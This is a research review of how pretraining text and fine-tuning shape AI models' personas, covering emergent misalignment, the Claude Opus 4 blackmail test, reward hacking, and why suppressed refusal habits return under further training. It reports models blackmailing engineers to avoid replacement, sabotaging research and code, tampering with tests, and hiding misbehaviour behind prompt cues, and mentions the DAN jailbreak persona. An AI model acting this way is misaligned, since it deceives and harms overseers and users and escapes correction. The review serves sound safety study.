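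The model that saw documents about bad AI throughout pretraining ended up at 27%, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, so reading such documents does not seem to simply make models misbehave. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning a bad behaviour early gives post-training a clearer target. The models that saw the documents only late stayed above 41%. Real stories about dangerous AI are spread throughout web text, so the model that saw the documents throughout is the closer match to ordinary pretraining.

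Tice and colleagues could do only one run of each model, and they didn't use reinforcement learning. They also tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting. When they added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, the models improved far less than with documents about specific dilemmas.

### The same documents in a stronger model

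OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens of good-AI documents, another on the same number of tokens of bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

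On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In chat, the model trained on bad-AI documents behaved about as well as the one trained on good-AI documents in all but two of the tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, the averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may help by making the subject more salient to the model.

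Training documents seem to matter most where later training doesn't settle how a model should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of fine-tuning data can override such an effect. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose ships' crews according to a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices in which the crew selected under the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with choices that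 favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

### How a narrow fault brings out a bad character

Fine-tuning can also bring out a bad persona unintentionally. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in response to unrelated questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

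Bayes' rule shows how a persona could connect insecure code with Nazis. Suppose that, judging by its earlier answers, the assistant is 98% likely to be a helpful expert, 1% likely to be a careless programmer and 1% likely to be a saboteur. Suppose also that these characters would hand over insecure code without warning the user 1%, 30% and 80% of the time, respectively.

| Examples of insecure code | Helpful expert | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
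|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 38% |
| 2 | 1% | 12% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 5% | 95% |

A saboteur is also more likely to lie and to wish people harm, so the change spreads to other subjects. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, all three characters would supply it, so the examples don't make any of them more likely. Fine-tuning need not follow Bayes' rule this closely, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the idea is somewhat too strong.

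*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the same effect from fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o with no safety training was just as susceptible, so the fine-tuning wasn't merely removing that training.

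### The texts behind the bad character

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text and got 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether the model misbehaved.

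The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the toxic persona, could make the original GPT-4o misbehave. Subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Most of the other nine leading features involved sarcasm or fiction, such as long passages of joke advice, satire, scathing reviews and fan fiction.

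This is good evidence for the persona account, because features formed on pretraining text control behaviour that appeared only after fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence for the argument about stories of dangerous AI, since none of the ten features was specifically about machines. Tice and colleagues also found that their documents about good AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, to give wrong answers. Its reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona, or the persona of AntiGPT or DAN, which are characters from text about chatbots. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a character that people describe in prompts to get around a chatbot's rules.

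### How completely good examples reverse it

The bad character is easy to suppress. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misbehaviour fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

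Dubiński and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on good behaviour can hide misbehaviour without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. The resulting model almost never misbehaved on the usual test questions. When it was also instructed to format its answer as Python code, it misbehaved 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction, while the original GPT-4o never did. The formatting instruction contained nothing bad for the model to copy.

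The contrast was much larger when one training set mixed good and bad examples. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions and 25% of the time with the formatting instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave harmful answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none about being bored on a road trip.

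These results suggest that training doesn't always select one character for all occasions, since the model learned to choose a character based on cues in the prompt. They also qualify the finding about insecure code for teaching. A GPT-4.1 model trained on those examples behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials. By the reasoning in the worked example, training on code that the user had requested should not have caused this misbehavior.

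### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

The best-known case of a developer blaming pretraining text for a model's behavior is a test of Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2025), the model learned that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. The scenario gave the model few options besides blackmail or accepting replacement, and according to Anthropic's safety report, it generally preferred ethical means when it had them.

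A year later, Anthropic said it believed the cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for such behaviour: Anthropic's alignment training had accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities had generalised badly, or a gap in safety training had let the model fall back on what it learned in pretraining. The paper concludes that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training had been ordinary chat, without the software tools that an agent uses. The paper suggests that in a dramatic scenario outside that training, the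 model treats the prompt as the opening of a story and continues it.

Some of their evidence supports this. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied only to the Claude character. It still misbehaved quite often under its own name, though. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none written specifically about blackmail, also reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

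The stories show that text about AI can change how a model acts, but not that such text caused the blackmail, just as a painkiller that works doesn't show that a lack of painkillers caused the headache. To show that, someone would have to remove the stories about dangerous AI from the pretraining data and run the same test. A model might also arrive at blackmail by planning. Kutasov and colleagues print a transcript in which the prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model reasoned that it couldn't do so once decommissioned.

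Developers can suppress the blackmail without establishing its cause. Training on examples in which the assistant avoided similar misconduct lowered the average misconduct rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which it also explained its values lowered the rate to 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

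A model can get a perfect score on one test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior on the test fell to nearly zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of misconduct by leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

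### Rewards as the cause

The main rival explanation is that post-training rewards misconduct directly. In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes get the reward by cheating (called reward hacking), for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though it didn't turn broadly malicious.

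Kutasov and colleagues argue against this explanation for the blackmail because misbehaviour fell during their reinforcement learning runs. But those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about the effects of rewarding programming and other skills. OpenAI's experiment is more relevant because its reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code and reasoning without any safety training. Behaviour improved on every chat test except the one for blackmail. So training for ability doesn't generally make a model behave worse, but it may not discourage blackmail.

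Rewards and pretraining text can also jointly shape a model's behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which emergent misalignment arose under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training made the model safe in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. When the researchers added pretraining-style documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, the wider misconduct disappeared. The rewards had taught the model to cheat, but whether it also misbehaved in other ways depended on what it had learned from text about characters who cheat.

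## Why suppressed habits return when training continues

Developers seldom stop training a model once they have suppressed a habit. They go on to teach it mathematics or programming, and customers then fine-tune it on their own data. The habit often comes back along the way, even when the new data has nothing to do with it. The usual explanation has three premises:

1. Suppression leaves in place whatever produces the habit.
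2. Later training changes parameters that the suppression depends on.
3. Those changes favour the old behaviour over anything else the model might do.

The argument needs the third premise because damage to the suppression could also leave the model incoherent or doing something new.

Most experiments on this question measure refusal. A base model tends to answer a harmful request, and post-training teaches it to decline. If it declines less often after further training, the older behaviour has returned.

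Ordinary amounts of fine-tuning can suppress a habit without erasing its internal representation. In small models, the output changes long before the representation decays. Fine-tuning on one novelist's books also brought back memorized passages from other novelists' books. Very long training or strong weight decay can erase the representation.

The second premise also has good support. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a model with one billion parameters that had learned to refuse harmful requests, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 59%, while its refusal rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, fell by 16.9 percentage points. Preference training for helpfulness lowered the same model's refusal rate by 32.2 points. The arithmetic reward had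 nothing to do with refusal, so the training must have changed something that refusal also depended on. The arithmetic run had a KL anchor, but an anchor constrains the model only on the training prompts.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known theory behind the third premise in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a model elastic if a small amount of further training returns it to roughly its state before post-training.

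One explanation starts from the link between prediction and compression. A good compressor gives short codes to probable text. A passage with probability 1/8 needs three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. The average code length is the cross-entropy loss measured in bits. A model trained on several data sets acts as one compressor for all of them, and the largest set has the most influence on which text gets short codes.

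Suppose 1,000 pretraining documents endorse a false belief 70% of the time, and 10 post-training documents always correct it. A model that fits all 1,010 documents together and can't tell the two sources apart endorses the belief 69% of the time.

The theorem concerns a large data set D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (post-training) and a still smaller addition D₃. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, on a scale that makes the two comparable. When k is very large and l very small,

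dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Adding a little new text therefore changes the compression of the small set about k times as much as that of the large one. For Olmo 3, k is about 131.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one stretches less. Stiffness represents the size of a data set, and stretch represents the change in the KL divergence between the model and that data set.

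The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three data sets together. In practice, post-training comes after pretraining, and text that is no longer in the training data can influence the model only through the parameters that pretraining produced. The theorem doesn't describe this influence. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities in every data set follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few continuations are very common and many are rare.

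The theorem also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define γ as a constant minus the code length per symbol, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they interpret the theorem's rising values as worsening compression. The theorem is better taken as a statement of the idea than as a proof of it, and most of the support has to come from experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

The experiments separate two parts of elasticity. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to stay as it is, and rebound is a post-trained model's tendency to return quickly to its pretrained state.

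To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT, had each one answer new prompts, and trained the checkpoints on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered two Llama 2 models, one Llama 3 model and three data sets. The widest gap was between 0.227 and 0.323, and the narrowest was between 0.1719 and 0.1721. But the two directions use different text, so the loss may be lower only because the earlier checkpoint's answers are easier to predict.

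To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They repeated the test with safe answers followed by unsafe ones. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers began the second round with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained state.

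Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in the larger ones. It was also faster in TinyLlama, a small model, when the checkpoint had seen more pretraining text, as the theory predicts. The pattern persisted in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, when the second stage used DPO, and when the negative reviews came first.

The second stage trained the models directly towards the opposite behaviour, which explains some of the fall without elasticity. The spring analogy also doesn't explain why the models that started with better scores ended with worse ones. A pull towards a single resting point would bring the scores together, but it wouldn't reverse their order. Perhaps a model trained on more film reviews of one kind learns more quickly from a few of the other kind.

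### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how a single step of SFT changes a model's behaviour. Their alignment score, S, is the probability that the model's answer belongs to a chosen set of answers, averaged over prompts. The set can be any kind of answer that a judge can recognise, such as safe answers, positive reviews or bad advice.

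In the simplest case, each answer is a single token, and a training step changes each token's logit separately. Let aᵢ be token i's share of the model's good answers, bᵢ its share of the bad ones, and pᵢ its share of the training text. With learning rate η, a step raises token i's logit by η times the difference between pᵢ and the model's own probability for that token. To a first approximation, the score then changes by

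ΔS = η S(1 − S) [Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²].

The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which is positive when the training text looks more like the model's good answers than its bad ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current output. Σaᵢ² measures how little the good answers vary in wording. It is 1 if the model always uses the same wording and 0.1 if it uses ten wordings equally often.

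Suppose the good behaviour is correcting a user's false belief and the bad one is agreeing with it. The learning rate is 0.1, and the model has two equally common wordings for whichever behaviour is rarer. The unrelated text contains none of these answers, and the opposing text uses those two wordings equally often.

| Model before the step | Rebound force | Change in S, unrelated text | Change in S, opposing text |
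|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 90% of the time, in one wording | −0.85 | −0.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Corrects 90% of the time, in ten wordings | −0.04 | −0.04 points | −0.5 points |
| Agrees 90% of the time, in one wording | +0.85 | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |

In the first row, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.85. Multiplying this by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 gives a fall of about 0.8 percentage points, even though the training text contains nothing about agreeing. With ten wordings, the fall almost disappears. In the last row, the rebound force is as strong as in the first, but it acts against the bad behaviour instead of the good one.

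The formula has no term for the base model. If the good and bad answers are equally narrow, the rebound force is zero at S = 50%, whether the base model agreed with users 70% of the time or never. In this simple case, the force pushes a model away from the extremes rather than back toward the base model's behavior.

In the simple case, a matrix called the kernel equals the identity matrix. In a real network, the kernel measures how much a training step on one piece of text changes the model's output on another, and it could reflect pretraining. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces in full-sized models, so their experiments test only whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

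The experiments used base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, each lightly trained to follow instructions. The main experiments used up to 8,192 examples per stage. Both safe and bad behaviour faded quickly once training reversed. For example, models that had become broadly misaligned after training on wrong advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice.

Narrow training was also less durable. The researchers taught Llama and Gemma to refuse using one fixed sentence, ten sentences, ordinary written refusals, or refusals rewritten in ten styles, from witty to technical. Among equally safe models, those trained more narrowly lost their safety faster, even when the next stage of training used ordinary instructions. This fits the formula, but a written refusal also gives a model more to learn from than a fixed sentence does.

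### The trace of earlier training

Further training can suppress a behaviour without returning the model to its base state. Huang and colleagues trained a behaviour in, trained it out until the score matched its original value, and then trained it in again. For safe answers, bad advice, and both positive and negative reviews, the model relearned faster the longer the first stage had lasted. A model back in its base state would have had to relearn the behaviour from the beginning.

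Under the formula, two models with the same score can learn at different speeds. Suppose a model corrects false beliefs 30% of the time and has ten equally common wordings for correcting and ten for agreeing. The new training text always uses one of the ten wordings for correcting. The driving force is then 0.1 and the rebound force 0.04, for a total of 0.14.

Suppose that after the training is reversed, the model again corrects people 30% of the time, but uses that one wording for 80% of its corrections. The driving force is now 0.8 and the rebound force is −0.12, for a total of 0.68. The model relearns almost five times as fast, although a test of how often it corrects people would show no difference.

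To look for such a trace, Huang and colleagues measured how probable the first-stage text still was after the behaviour had returned to its original level. These are average log-probabilities per token in one run of Gemma 2 2B, where values closer to zero mean more probable text:

| First-stage text | No first stage | After 128 steps and reversal | After 1,024 steps and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
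| Safe answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.041 |
| Positive film reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.874 |

The probability of the safe answers never fell back to the base model's value in any of the three runs. After the longest first stage, a typical token in those answers was still about 40% more probable than in the base model. A pull towards pretraining may still exist, but it did not fully undo the effects of later training.

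Part of this difference may come from the reversal stage, which used text of the same kind. A model trained on thousands of negative film reviews also gets better at predicting positive ones. A longer first stage may take longer to reverse, which would add more of this training. A control model trained only on the second-stage text would show how much of the trace comes from the first stage.

### Whether ordinary fine-tuning leads back to the base model

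Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested the third premise with harmless data. They fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 examples chosen from a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. One selection had the largest gradients, meaning that each example pushed hard on the parameters. Another had gradients of medium size. Afterwards they measured how far each model's output was from that of its pretrained version and that of the original assistant, using KL divergence:

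| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained version | Distance from original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on the examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and did more damage to safety. The share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with large gradients, but only to 5.8% with medium ones.

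Still, Llama lost some safety but stayed much closer to the original assistant than to its pretrained version. Also, the examples with large gradients were mainly tasks with very short answers, such as classification. If the pretrained versions tend to give shorter answers too, part of the shift may be a change in answer length.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the assistant's parameters back towards the pretrained ones. They looked only at the parameters that post-training had changed most. Their measure is 1 for a perfect match in direction and 0 for no relation. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the measure averaged 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. In part of Llama's last layer, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102. The middle layers of both models showed almost no relation.

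The parameters therefore seem to move mostly neither towards nor away from their pretrained values, with at best a slight tendency to return to them. But an old behaviour can return without any such tendency. If suppression is a small change that leaves the mechanism behind the old behaviour intact, then almost any parameter movement that damages this change will expose the behaviour again. This version of the third premise fits the evidence better than the spring analogy does.

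### What the model saw last

The same later training can weaken suppression by different amounts, even in models that behaved alike before it. Lu and colleagues made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind: web pages, web pages selected with a different filter, writing about norms and values, safety text, mathematics, or machine-written educational text. The safety text described harmful situations, gave unsafe draft responses and criticised them. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse, and the same DPO.

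After SFT, the copy that had read safety text last refused 88.2% of harmful requests, and the one that had read ordinary web pages refused 89.5%. Further training then separated them. The table gives the refusal each model lost, in percentage points:

| Text seen last in pretraining | Lost in DPO | Lost in arithmetic training |
|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 37.8 | – |
| Web pages | 32.2 | 16.9 |
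| Safety text | 24.0 | 6.1 |

The two copies learned arithmetic equally well. In one pair of DPO runs, their parameters also moved equally far, so the safety text didn't protect refusal by making the model harder to train. In Pythia, another model family, the same comparison gave losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points after DPO.

The order of the training text made a large difference. Two more copies trained on both the safety text and the filtered web pages, in opposite orders. The copy that trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points during DPO, compared with about 36 for the copy that trained on it first.

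It is less clear which feature of the text provides the protection. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but didn't protect consistently, so the model probably wasn't just learning phrases. Yet the educational text, which wasn't about safety, gave partial protection, and after DPO the copy trained on it did not differ significantly from the safety copy in overall refusal rate.

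The benefit also shrinks as pretraining gets longer. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss by 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, by 3.0 points (an uncertain estimate) at 504 billion, and by about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. The effect was clear when the last text was 0.1% to 1% as long as the earlier pretraining text. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean 15 to 150 billion tokens.

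The protection also made the safety copy refuse more harmless requests and lowered its score on general ability tests by 0.9 points. When a classifier rated the outputs for harm, the two copies differed only weakly, if at all, so a model that keeps its refusal habit is not necessarily safer.

### Mixing post-training data into pretraining

Developers can also mix some of a model's post-training data into its pretraining data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested this in models with 135 million and one billion parameters. They pretrained the smaller models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on either music-related text or instructions, and finally on 200 million tokens of other data, such as chemistry text. For some of these models, they mixed up to one full copy of the music or instruction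 data into the web text.

In a test with music followed by chemistry, early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music text immediately after post-training, but after the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure had a lower loss on music. Broader tests with all four combinations of data showed a similar advantage, as did the larger models.

Early exposure gave these models more practice in total, so Feng and colleagues also compared models that saw each music example exactly once. Saving all the examples for post-training gave the best result immediately afterwards, but moving some of them into pretraining gave a better result after the chemistry stage. In other tests, mixing a little web text into post-training or switching off random parts of the network during it added protection, though the web text helped less in the larger models.

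The proposed explanation uses a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is a product u·v of two weights. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, training can't change either. A feature that pretraining never used therefore stays unavailable, and post-training has to alter features that other tasks share. Later training then overwrites those changes. A small amount of early exposure gives the new ability its own features, which training on later tasks doesn't change.

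Real networks are not linear, and their weights are rarely exactly zero. Still, the linear model shows that the second premise might fail when a suppression doesn't depend on shared parameters, because later training should then damage it less. Feng and colleagues measured loss, not behaviour such as refusal, so this remains untested for an assistant's habits.

### Are early habits harder to remove?

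These two studies' different results on timing are both consistent with an ability lasting longer when the model still has it as post-training begins. Safety text worked best when it came last, while music text helped when it appeared early. But the early music text was mixed into pretraining, whereas the early safety text came in a single block, followed by 500 million tokens of other text.

Other evidence is mixed. Feng and colleagues cite work by Sam and colleagues in which safety measures had more effect the earlier in pretraining they began. In the experiments with documents about good and bad AI, post-training eroded good behaviour least when the documents had appeared throughout pretraining, but it reduced bad behaviour about as much whether the model had learned it throughout pretraining or late.

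A model learns habits from web text early, but it also keeps training on examples of them throughout pretraining. The order experiment suggests that learning a behaviour early doesn't protect it by itself, so the repetition probably matters more. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to teach a habit with the same number of examples at different points in pretraining, then suppress it in the same way and compare how fast it returns.

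### Return through training and return through context

Elasticity and the rebound force both describe changes to a model's parameters, so neither applies when a habit returns because the prompt has changed. In one case, a formatting instruction brought back misbehaviour that later training seemed to have removed. The model had learned to suppress the misbehaviour only in some contexts.

Even when habits return through training, each theory explains only part of the process. Elasticity concerns habits from pretraining, but it treats all the training as simultaneous. The theory of Huang and colleagues follows SFT step by step, but it assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable, which isn't true of pretraining. It therefore covers only behaviour learned in fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues leave DPO and reinforcement learning for later work.

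The recovered books fall between the two, because the models learned the text in pretraining and later fine-tuning brought it back. This recovery still fits the earlier suggestion that such fine-tuning rewards recall, since passages from a novel are closer to a model's memorized prose than to an assistant's paraphrases.
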